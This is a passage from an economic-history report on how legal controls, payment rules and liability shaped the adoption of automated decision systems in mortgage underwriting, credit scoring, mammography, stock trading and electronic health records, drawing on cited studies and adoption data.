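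where p is the probability of default, each x is a fact such as the size of the down payment, and the weights b come from the data. The lender converts the result into points and sets a cutoff.

### Consumer credit before and after Regulation B

Credit scorecards predate the law that governs them. The economist David Durand used statistics to separate good instalment loans from bad ones in 1941, and Fair, Isaac sold its first scorecard in 1958. Thomas (2000) recounts in *A Survey of Credit and Behavioural Scoring* that credit card issuers of the late 1960s received more applications than their staff could judge. Those that turned to scoring found that it also predicted default better than people did.

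The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status in lending, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system as one that the lender builds from samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validates by accepted statistical methods, and revalidates periodically. This standard protects applicants and also rewards lenders for meeting it. Lenders may use a scorecard that falls short, but only one that meets the standard may give points for age, and even then not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over.

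Lenders adopted scoring before the standard existed. Thomas still credits the Act with scoring's complete acceptance, since a lender could justify a statistical decision more easily than a loan officer's hunch. That would support the weak form of the controls claim, but it is a historian's judgment rather than a measured effect, and the credit card boom could also explain the acceptance. There is no reliable count of the share of decisions that lenders scored in those years, so we can't tell whether it passed 10% before the standard took effect in 1977.

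Regulation B also applied to mortgages, so they are a better test of whether lenders needed a legal standard for scoring before they could automate. Mortgage lenders had that standard by the late 1970s but took almost 20 more years to automate. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, a Freddie Mac executive conceded that the mortgage industry was one of the last to embrace technology, although card and car lenders had long used scores. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) reports that many mortgage lenders doubted credit scores would help them much. A house secures the loan, and economists of the time thought default depended mainly on whether the borrower owed more than the house was worth.

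### Copying underwriters or predicting default

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began work on an expert system called CLUES in 1991 and introduced it in 1993. Falling interest rates had led many homeowners to refinance at the same time, and the company was short of qualified underwriters. Countrywide wanted to process more loans per employee, not to change which loans it made.

The developers watched expert underwriters and tried to write down what they did. Some decisions were easy to write down because the applicant passed every test. In harder cases, an underwriter might let a large down payment make up for high debts, but the underwriter could not state a general rule for when to do so. Foote and colleagues recount that such systems made underwriting faster and more consistent, but that by 1995 people in the industry seriously questioned their accuracy.

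The experts' own poor forecasting was part of the problem. Mortgage defaults are rare, so an underwriter gets little feedback. Someone who approves 500 loans a year, of which 1% eventually default, has five failures a year to learn from, and they may come years after the decision. MYCIN's builders copied specialists who were good at choosing antibiotics, but a system that copied underwriters perfectly would predict defaults as poorly as they did.

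PMI, which insured lenders against default, had been working since the 1980s on a statistical system called AURA that gave each loan a risk score from 1 to 100. In the early 1990s, Freddie Mac studied its records of past loans and turned the results into a one-page worksheet that added up risk points. An acceptable loan could have at most 15 points.

| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the house's value | 90% (0 points) | 90% (0 points) |
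| Credit score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) |
| Total | 14: acceptable | 17: too risky |

Traditional guidelines typically limited debt payments to 36% of income. An underwriter who applied that limit strictly would have rejected loan A immediately, but the limit would not have ruled out loan B.

Foote and colleagues describe a test of the worksheet on about 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought from one lender and later came to doubt. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours. Human underwriters took six months to review all of them. Both methods approved about half the loans, but not the same ones. Over the next three years, loans that the worksheet rejected had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those it approved. Loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved.

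Freddie Mac's researchers later ran the same group of loans through the 1995 version of its software, Loan Prospector. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) report in *Automated Underwriting* how often borrowers fell 90 days behind, relative to the group's average.

| Loan Prospector | Underwriters | Share of loans | Relative delinquency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
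| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the underwriters and the software disagreed, the software was right far more often. Overall, the loans the underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate of about 1.03 times the average, slightly worse than the 0.96 for those they marked "caution". The 2000 version of the software accepted many more loans, 87% of the total, yet their delinquency rate was only 0.70 times the average.

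Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac, and the loans came from one lender's affordable-housing programme. The test covered only loans that had been made, so it gives no direct evidence about applicants whom lenders had turned away. Still, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to easily explain. 1995 is therefore a reasonable capability date, although lenders could not confirm it from these loans until some years later.

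### What an "accept" was worth

A lender that sells its mortgages has to meet the buyer's standards. Many lenders followed the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered mortgage buyers, even for loans they meant to keep. Both companies piloted underwriting software in 1994 and released it the following year. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines, and didn't begin to apply rules much like Freddie Mac's until around 1997.

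An "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that the loan met Freddie Mac's standards and that Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. A loan marked "caution" went to a human underwriter, who could still approve it, so the software could not reject a loan by itself.

Other systems could not give this assurance because PMI or Countrywide could program the buyers' published rules into a computer, but not the secret formula that determined whether Freddie Mac would buy a loan to a borrower with unusually high debts. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reports that Countrywide and Norwest, another large lender, had used their own systems successfully for several years before the buyers' versions spread through the industry. Pafenberg (2004) likewise finds in *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* that the transformation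 began in earnest only when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac marketed their software to lenders.

This is good evidence for the controls claim, although the control came from a customer rather than a regulator. It is not conclusive, because the two companies also had vast records of past loans and the money to distribute software widely. Desktop Underwriter helps separate the effect of assurance from that of better prediction, since at first it offered mainly assurance. Some lenders adopted it, but in 1997 it handled only 9% of Fannie Mae's purchases, compared with 22% for Loan Prospector at Freddie Mac. After it gained statistical rules, its share rose to 56% in three years. Assurance seems to have been enough to start adoption, and better prediction may have helped speed it up, though a refinancing boom in 1998 would have raised use anyway.

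### Did lenders also escape liability?

When a lender sells a mortgage, it gives "representations and warranties", which are promises that the loan meets the buyer's standards. If a promise is false, the buyer can make the lender take the loan back. Releasing the lender from these promises transfers liability from the lender to the buyer.

Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), a lender does not have to warrant the borrower's creditworthiness or the loan's eligibility for purchase if the underwriting software rates the loan "Approve/Eligible". The lender is still responsible for false or incomplete data, and this waiver does not cover the property's value or condition. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a lender loses the waiver if it sets aside the software's recommendation and makes its own decision.

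It is less clear that this drove adoption in the 1990s, because Fannie Mae's current rule gives no start date for the waiver. The earliest waiver with a firm date, October 2000, is narrower. According to ALTA's *Freddie Mac Enhances Loan Prospector Tools* (2000), lenders could skip the appraisal on some "accept" loans for a $200 fee, which also freed them from warranties on the property's value and condition. By then the software already handled more than half of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases, so this waiver cannot explain its rise. A waiver of warranties on creditworthiness may have begun earlier and mattered more.

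### The human signature on government-insured loans

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages for borrowers who often have small down payments. Until May 1998, it required an underwriter to review each applicant's credit personally. HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000) explains that an "accept" from an approved automated system could then replace that review. The FHA dropped the requirement for human sign-off in those cases, but it controlled the software by deciding which systems qualified and what score counted as an "accept".

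One underwriter objected that a qualified person should still sign off on every loan. HUD, the housing department that oversees the FHA, answered that someone at the lender still had to certify the data and an underwriter had to review the property.

Automated systems handled 29.9% of FHA loans in 2000, and officials expected 40% the next year, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had reached about that level in 1998, so FHA lending was roughly two years behind. That gap is a rough estimate of how long the sign-off rule delayed adoption. It may be too high, because FHA borrowers tended to be riskier and the software may have suited them less well.

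### From 38,000 loans to most of the market

ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002) gives the number of loans evaluated each year. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) collects the shares below from the two companies' annual reports.

| Year | Loans evaluated by Loan Prospector | Share of Freddie Mac's purchases | Share of Fannie Mae's purchases using Desktop Underwriter |
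|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 38,248 | – | – |
| 1996 | 203,424 | – | – |
| 1997 | 528,809 | 22% | 9% |
| 1998 | 2.07 million | 36% | 22% |
| 1999 | 3.03 million | 50% | 39% |
| 2000 | 3.80 million | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 7.38 million | 62% | 59% |

Adoption was slow in the first years, mainly because of cost. In late 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400, and lenders also had to buy equipment and train staff. One lender told a trade journal that it loved the system but found it "still not cost-effective". The software also connected poorly with lenders' other systems. Neither company accepted the other's approvals, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both.

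During the 1998 boom, each automated decision saved lenders more than it had the year before, because without automation they would have had to hire many underwriters at short notice. In the inequality for when automation is worthwhile, the saving b rose while the error rate and the rules stayed much the same.

Even so, the software handled only 50% and 39% of the two companies' purchases in 1999, compared with the 80% to 85% they had projected. Usage later levelled off at around 60%, partly because the companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had assessed with other systems. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) puts the share of all home mortgages handled by automated systems, including those other ones, at about two thirds by 2002. In 2023, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled around two thirds of new mortgages.

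These figures include loans that the software processed but passed to a person. Gates and colleagues report that the 2002 version accepted between 83% and 90% of applications, depending on household income. If it handled 60% of loans and accepted 85% of them, it cleared about 51% of all loans without a human credit review. Counting only loans cleared this way, automation reached half of all loans around 2002 rather than 2000.

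### Faster decisions, larger loans

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used the difference between the two systems as a natural experiment, comparing lenders that first adopted Loan Prospector with those that first adopted Desktop Underwriter, before and after 1994. Both groups automated at the same time, but only Loan Prospector brought new lending rules. Lenders seem to have chosen the system of whichever company already bought most of their loans, not the one whose rules they preferred. To allow for local conditions, the study compared loans to borrowers with similar incomes in the same ZIP code and year.

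At the Loan Prospector lenders, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 22%, a relative increase of roughly 10%. The effect was close to zero for loans that Loan Prospector's rules were unlikely to affect, such as those sold to Fannie Mae, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the increase. The size of the effect is less certain, because an earlier draft, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2024), put the increase in high loan-to-income lending at around 30%.

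Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared processing times for both groups with those of similar lenders that had adopted neither system. Loans closed 3.6 days sooner with Loan Prospector and 3.0 days sooner with Desktop Underwriter, while rejections came 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. Gates and colleagues, by contrast, write that the software cut the processing of an application from days or weeks to minutes. Both can be true, because automating the central decision removed only a small part of the wait for a mortgage, which also needs an appraisal, a search of property records and a good deal of paperwork.

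A naive comparison of applications from 2018 and 2019 gives the opposite result, with those that went through automated underwriting taking about four days longer on average. By then most lenders used the software to some extent, and the applications they processed without it probably differed in other ways.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan disagree with Foote and colleagues about how much automated underwriting affected house prices. Foote and colleagues accept that the software let people borrow more relative to their incomes, but find only a small effect on prices. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, another paper on their side, concludes that looser lending rules did not drive the boom of the 2000s, and that rising prices led to larger mortgages. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this view rests partly on the assumption that lenders adopted the technology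 as soon as it appeared. If adoption was gradual, its effects should have been too, and they estimate that adoption could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005.

The yearly figures clearly support Johnson and Tzur-Ilan on the speed of adoption. The industry ran 38,248 loans through the system in its first year and 7.38 million in its seventh, so adoption was not immediate. Their national price estimate is much weaker, because it assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first few and that local price increases add up across the country.

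They also found that house prices began to move together more closely in counties whose lenders shared a system. When thousands of lenders use the same rules, a mistake in those rules affects all of them at once. A lender could miss this risk even if it checked every loan file for errors.

### Which banks adopted small-business scoring first

Banks began to score small-business loans in the mid-1990s, often using the owner's personal credit history. In *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, Akhavein, Frame and White (2005) used a hazard model to study when large American banking organisations adopted the method. The model estimates how a bank's characteristics affect its chance of adopting in a given period if it has not yet done so.

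Larger organisations adopted earlier, as did those in the New York Federal Reserve district. So did organisations with fewer separately chartered banks but more branches, perhaps because a central office could impose one system on all of them. Regulation B also covers business credit and was the same for every bank in the study, so it cannot explain why some adopted years before others, whereas size and internal organisation can. But the study doesn't show how much faster or slower the banks would have adopted under a different rule.

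### The dates for lending

| Kind of date | Consumer credit scoring | Mortgage underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the 1960s | 1995 |
| Permission | None needed | 1995 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; 1998 for FHA loans |
| Control | 1977 for the validation standard | 1995 if the buyers' own limits and contracts count; otherwise 2013–14 |
| 10% | No reliable date | About 1997 |
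| 50% | No reliable date | About 2000 by use; about 2002 without a human credit review |

The mortgage dates fit the controls claim better than the dates for trading or eye screening do, if private controls count. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set the limits, tested the models against past loans and were ready to buy the loans the software approved. But they supplied a better predictor and a new control in the same product, so the dates don't show whether lenders had been waiting for the predictor or the control. PMI's early system suggests that prediction alone was not enough, and CLUES suggests that a large lender did not need assurance from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to start automating.

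### Warranties and rules after 2008

Automated underwriting did not obviously cause the mortgage crisis. Credit Slips noted in 2006 that lenders still typically underwrote riskier subprime loans by hand. But the largest private mortgage insurer partly blamed the two systems for rising delinquencies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Underwriting Blamed for Weakening Credit Performance, Called Intrusive*. Zhao describes brokers and lenders who entered false incomes or inflated house values, which no scorecard could detect from those numbers alone.

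Warranties should have discouraged this, since on paper they kept the lender strictly liable for its data. *Representations and Warranties*, a book chapter on the crisis, points out that they failed to stop the wave of bad loans, and argues that faith in them may have made matters worse. A promise to buy back a loan is worth little if the lender has gone bankrupt, and lending was reckless while nobody expected to pay. After the crisis people did expect to pay, and the chapter links liability for old loans to banks' withdrawal from the market and overly tight lending.

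The housing finance regulator responded by making liability more predictable. Freddie Mac's *Quality Control and Enforcement Practices* describes the new framework, which applies to loans sold from January 2013. Once a borrower has established an acceptable payment history, Freddie Mac gives up its remedies for certain underwriting mistakes, whether a machine or a person approved the loan.

From January 2014, federal rules also required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower could repay. A temporary provision treated loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy as meeting a protected standard, and lenders could rely on an automated approval to show that a loan qualified. For several years, the software's approval therefore had legal as well as commercial value. The rules tightened lending without bringing back manual underwriting, although Foote and colleagues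 found that the average time to close a refinancing had risen from about 20 days in 2005 to about 50.

Controls on automated house valuations took longer. Congress called for quality standards in 2010, regulators issued the final rule in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. Lenders used automated valuations throughout this period.

### Machine learning and the duty to give reasons

Lenders can now replace the scorecard's fixed weights with machine learning, which finds more complicated patterns. The main legal difficulty comes from an old requirement in Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

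A scorecard makes it easy to rank the reasons for a denial. Suppose an applicant receives 15 points for the share of available credit in use and 20 for length of credit history, while approved applicants average 45 and 30. The shortfalls are 30 and 10 points, so heavy use of credit is the first reason. In a machine-learning model, the effect of a short history may depend on how much credit the applicant uses, so neither factor has a single point value. Lenders can estimate each factor's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other factors, but different methods can rank the reasons differently.

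The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers Regulation B, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons, however complex their models are. In September 2023 it added that lenders may not simply choose the nearest reason from a sample form. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the Act and the regulation themselves require lenders to give reasons. In November 2025 it proposed to drop Regulation B's "disparate impact" test, under which a model that appears neutral can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. Banks also have to follow supervisors' guidance on managing model risk.

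These duties have not prevented automation. Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess personal loans for banks and other lenders, reported in 2025 that it had fully automated more than 90% of the loans made through its platform. The figure is self-reported and excludes refused applications, but it shows that the notice requirement is compatible with very little human involvement, at least for loans much smaller than a mortgage.

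European law puts more weight on human involvement. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on it. The law's limits on automated decisions therefore still apply when a bank employee routinely follows the score. The AI Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, though the duties for such systems have been postponed until December 2027.

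An AI agent that only collects payslips and enters the figures into an existing scorecard leaves the reasons for a refusal as clear as before. If a language model made the credit decision itself, it could readily write a plausible explanation for a refusal, but the lender would still have to establish that the stated reasons had actually led to the decision.

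## Rule changes that work as natural experiments

In mortgage underwriting, better technology and a new control arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. A change in use is easier to attribute to a rule when the technology stays nearly the same, especially if the rule applies to some stocks, hospitals or states before others.

### Paying for computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether they need follow-up. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, but by 2008 they used it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare.

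Medicare had begun to pay for it in between. Congress required coverage in 2000, and the agency that runs Medicare increased the payment in 2002, so sources give different dates. Health Imaging's *AIM*, reporting on a study by Fenton and colleagues, dates national coverage to 2000, while *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* says Medicare was paying by 2002.

| Year | Share of Medicare screening mammograms read with the software |
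|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% |
| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2008 | 74% |

The first two figures come from Fenton and colleagues' sample of patients aged 68 to 89. The last two come from the national Medicare records in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), so the change of source may explain part of the jump from 2003 to 2004. Use of computer-aided detection probably passed 10% in about 2002 and 50% in about 2005.

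In 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 for each use, so a practice that read 3,000 Medicare mammograms a year could collect about $57,000 from images it was already taking. This helps explain why payment worked here when the billing code for retinal screening did not. Before a primary care clinic could bill for retinal screening, it had to buy a camera and find the patients.

Better accuracy doesn't explain the rise. Researchers later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

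| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software found a smaller share of cancers when using it. The software was not assigned at random, and it helped radiologists find slightly more cases of a very early form of breast cancer. But a large benefit would probably have shown up in more than 600,000 mammograms.

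Radiologists in 2002 did not have this comparison, and some may have believed that the software worked. Health Imaging cites an estimate from earlier studies that using it on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers but also lead to 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women.

Coverage increased use even though the technology's capability was unproven and no new control limited harm. The FDA had approved it three years earlier, and a radiologist still had to interpret every image. Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for coverage, and Congress had closed its own office for assessing technology in 1995.

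This case lacks a comparison group, which weakens it. Clinics were also switching from film to digital images, and *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes a shortage of radiologists trained to read mammograms, which Medicare meant the higher payment to address. The shortage alone might have raised demand for the software. In 2008 private offices used it on 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%, a gap that fits a profit motive but is small. Still, neither the shortage nor the switch to digital images explains very well why use stayed low for three years after approval and then rose steeply.

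### Automatic quotes on the New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE's switch to automatic quotes in 2003 has a comparison group. Until then, specialists and their clerks typed in the best available bid and offer for each stock. The new software, called autoquote, published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Trading algorithms could then quickly detect an unusually wide gap between bid and offer and place an order inside it.

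The exchange introduced autoquote for six heavily traded stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and added the rest on 27 May. It had intended autoquote to free its clerks to handle another kind of quote, but a dispute with data vendors delayed that plan until June. Until then, autoquote was the only change to the structure of the market.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, wanted to know whether algorithmic trading narrows the spread between bid and offer. A simple comparison of stocks could mislead, because algorithms may prefer stocks whose spreads are already narrow. They used the model

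L = α + γ + βA + δX + ε

where L is a stock's spread on a given day and A is the amount of algorithmic trading in it. The terms α and γ absorb lasting differences between stocks and changes that affect the whole market on one day, X stands for other influences such as volatility, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Hendershott and colleagues first estimated how much of A was due to autoquote, then used only that part to estimate β, the effect on the spread. Autoquote served as what economists call an instrument. The method works only if autoquote affected spreads through algorithmic trading and not in some other way.

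The first step matters more than the second for adoption. The exchange's records did not identify orders that came from computers, so Hendershott and colleagues counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports). In the most active fifth of stocks, message traffic rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived. They found it hard to imagine that people would have changed their behaviour nearly that much.

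The 50% rise in messages may have come from the same algorithms placing and cancelling more orders, rather than from algorithms making a larger share of trades. The figure also seems to be the raw increase over the period, which could include some growth that would have happened without autoquote. After Hendershott and colleagues removed the common trend, the correlation between autoquote and message traffic was 0.15 in the largest stocks and close to zero in the smallest. Most small stocks switched to autoquote on the last day of the rollout, which left little to compare them with.

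The instrument also scored only about 7 on a standard test of its strength, below the 10 that many economists now want. The exchange did not order the stocks randomly. It favoured active stocks and specialists who welcomed new technology, though Hendershott and colleagues found no other systematic differences.

The results for spreads suggest that the change was real. In the largest stocks, the gap between the quoted price and the midpoint of bid and offer narrowed by about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price, compared with an average gap of 5.3 basis points over 2001 to 2005.

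Autoquote was a permissive change because it made algorithms more useful without limiting the harm a faulty one could do. It was also only one of many steps in the growth of message traffic, which rose in large stocks from about 35 messages a minute in early 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005, the equivalent of almost five successive rises of 50%. Specialists still executed most trades by hand after autoquote, which was introduced four years before Regulation NMS took effect.

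### Privacy laws and electronic records

The best natural experiments on protective rules concern electronic health records. Software that gives advice depends on these records, and a hospital that installs them takes on new legal duties and risks, though the records themselves don't make decisions.

Some states limit when hospitals can disclose patient information without the patient's permission. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008) studied 2,910 hospitals and estimated that these laws reduced adoption of electronic records by about 24%. Health Imaging reports that the later version, published in *Management Science*, put the reduction at 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall.

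A simple comparison gives the opposite result, with hospitals in states with privacy laws slightly more likely to have electronic records. But those states were also richer and more populous, so their hospitals might have bought more technology anyway. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for factors that made a state more likely to have a privacy law without affecting hospitals directly. They chose the share of residents who had signed up to block telemarketing calls and the state's opposition to a federal law on identity documents. Using only the differences in privacy law that these measures predicted, they found 27% lower adoption in the 2005 data, significant only at the 10% level.

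The estimate depends on those instruments being valid. Patients who dislike telemarketers may also object to electronic records regardless of the law, and a hospital might hesitate to adopt them for that reason. The estimated effect of the privacy law would then include the effect of patients' attitudes.

Miller and Tucker's evidence on how the laws work makes the result more credible. A hospital gains more from electronic records if it can exchange them with its neighbours. In states without privacy laws, each additional local hospital with electronic records made others about 7% more likely to adopt them, but they found no such effect in states with the laws. They also found no significant effect on intensive-care monitoring systems, whose data rarely leave the hospital, though that estimate was imprecise.

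Cost may also have mattered. Tucker explained in Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records* that a hospital may need special filters and access controls to comply with state law. Deven McGraw, a health privacy advocate, objected that the study used old data. The study also had few chances to observe what happens when a state adds a protection, because only four of the 19 changes in state law that Miller and Tucker recorded strengthened privacy protection, while 15 weakened it.

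A study of health information exchanges, a related technology, suggests that privacy rules can also help adoption. These exchanges pass records between otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) compared states that offered incentives, usually money, with states that regulated privacy and states that did both. *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016) also reports the results.

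| What the state enacted | Effect on health information exchanges, 2004–2009 |
|---|---|
| Privacy rules alone | Fewer exchanges |
| Incentives alone | No measurable gain |
| Incentives and a requirement of patient consent | 11% net increase in the likelihood of a working exchange |

Exchanges in the last group of states also reported fewer problems with privacy concerns, as we would expect if the consent rule reassured people. But states chose their own laws, and a legislature that funds exchanges and also works out a consent rule may simply be more committed to making the exchanges succeed.

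### An audit trail that a lawyer can use

An electronic record shows who did what and when, which is the kind of audit trail people often want from AI agents. It can help a hospital prove that its staff followed the rules, but it can also help a patient's lawyer. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) describes a case in which a patient who became quadriplegic after surgery first blamed the surgeon. The lawsuit changed direction after time stamps in the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present throughout.

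During the 1990s and 2000s, more and more states adopted rules that made it easier to obtain electronic records for a lawsuit. Before that, opposing lawyers had often agreed to leave such records out. Miller and Tucker followed hospitals from 1994 to 2007 and found that the rules made hospitals one third less likely to adopt electronic records.

The effect was stronger in states with more malpractice suits in which electronic records could be useful evidence. It was also stronger among small hospitals, which may find it harder to pay for the systems and experts a lawsuit requires. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that computer and forensic experts raised the cost of assembling a legal team by about half.

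Many of the state rules took effect only in 2006 or 2007, which left little time to observe their effects. Miller and Tucker also treated all the rules as equivalent, although some of them limited burdensome requests. Hospitals may also have overestimated the danger. One survey of 41 malpractice cases found none in which an automated record had hurt the defence.

Even so, this is direct evidence against a simple version of the controls claim. These states clarified the law on electronic evidence and strengthened accountability, and hospitals adopted less. Clearer law removed one of Pindyck's reasons to wait, but it also increased the share of the loss a hospital could expect to bear.

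### Liability for doctors and suppliers

Liability had an even larger effect on medical implants, but on their invention rather than their use. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money than Vitek. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone saw that they could face similar suits, and some stopped selling to implant makers.

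*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who had better access to foreign polymers. This second comparison makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients had lost confidence in implants.

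In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they took no part in designing or making. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as illustrative rather than as a precise estimate of the law's effect.

The suppliers could leave because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo point out that the same could happen in artificial intelligence, where large companies sell general-purpose inputs to many industries and small firms build products on them. Suppose a model developer earns 1% of its revenue from medical start-ups that would go bankrupt after one large lawsuit. If courts then let patients seek compensation from the developer, it might stop serving medicine altogether, in which case shifting liability to the vendor would not help adoption.

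Lower liability can also discourage new technology. Some states have capped the damages patients can receive for harms such as pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% where such caps applied, mostly after five years. The decline was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. They argue that doctors buy some devices to protect themselves from lawsuits and have less reason to do so when lawsuits cost less.

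Patents are a poor measure of adoption, since many patented devices never reach a hospital and hospitals can use old devices more without any new patents. But Galasso and Luo also cite research by Avraham and Schanzenbach on what doctors did. Liability had a small effect on which treatments they used. After states capped damages, heart patients became 1.25 to 2 percentage points less likely to receive a major procedure. Use of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon, fell by about 2 points, while bypass surgery rose by about half a point.

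### Knowing what the regulator wants

A company that develops a new device also has to learn what evidence will satisfy the FDA. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in approval than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

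Approval times had little to do with how novel the device was, and they fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern distinguishes uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can reduce the second kind without lowering its standard by writing down what it wants.

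Stern's study is some of the best evidence that a more mature control can speed things up, although Stern measured approval times, not hospitals' use of the devices. The FDA also did not publish its guidelines at random. It may have written them once it understood a type of device well, in which case approvals might have become faster even without the guidelines.

Testing can also help buyers. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) used differences between United States and European Union rules for medical devices. They found signs that the stricter American requirements gave the market valuable information about quality, though they also raised the cost of entry and delayed products. In an earlier version of the study, their model implied that the market would shut down because of the risk if required testing provided no information. This is the strongest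 form of the reassurance argument, but it rests on a model rather than an observed market collapse.

By contrast, the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of work by Parker Rogers, argues that lighter regulation of medical devices can speed up innovation and even make products safer. The two findings may be compatible, because some required testing could be valuable even if further paperwork is not.

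### Germany's rules for high-frequency traders

Germany's law on high-frequency trading took effect in May 2013, almost five years before MiFID II applied across the EU. FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014) lists three main duties for members of Eurex, the German derivatives exchange. High-frequency traders needed a licence, firms had to mark orders that came from algorithms, and the exchange had to limit the number of orders relative to trades and charge for excessive use. BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) shows that the law also covered minimum price steps.

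In principle, comparing German exchanges with others in Europe before and after the 2013 law would be a good test. Algorithmic trading should then have grown faster in Germany than elsewhere if missing controls had been holding firms back, and more slowly if controls are mainly a burden.

Data on use are too thin to show whether Germany's high-frequency trading law changed how much firms automate. According to Deutsche Bundesbank's *Significance and impact of high-frequency trading in the German capital market* (2016), high-frequency trading accounted for nearly half of activity in the most liquid American and European markets. It also cites a 2014 estimate of 24% to 43% of European share trading, depending on the definition, but neither figure isolates Germany. The Bundesbank's own detailed data start in July 2013, so they contain no period before the law. *The German High-Frequency Trading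 Act* (Haferkorn and Zimmermann, 2015) examines market quality, not how much firms automate.

Other features of the German rules would complicate even a better study. The duties started at different times, and the licence requirement applied from November 2013 or February 2014, according to Deutsche Börse's *Balancing regulatory requirements*. Some of the safeguards were not new, as the exchange had long paused trading when prices moved too sharply (E-Finance Lab, 2013). A limit on orders per trade would also reduce message traffic, the measure in the autoquote study, even if algorithms traded just as many shares as before. The German case gives no usable estimate in either direction, though strict rules clearly did not end high-frequency trading in Europe.

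### Payment and liability compared

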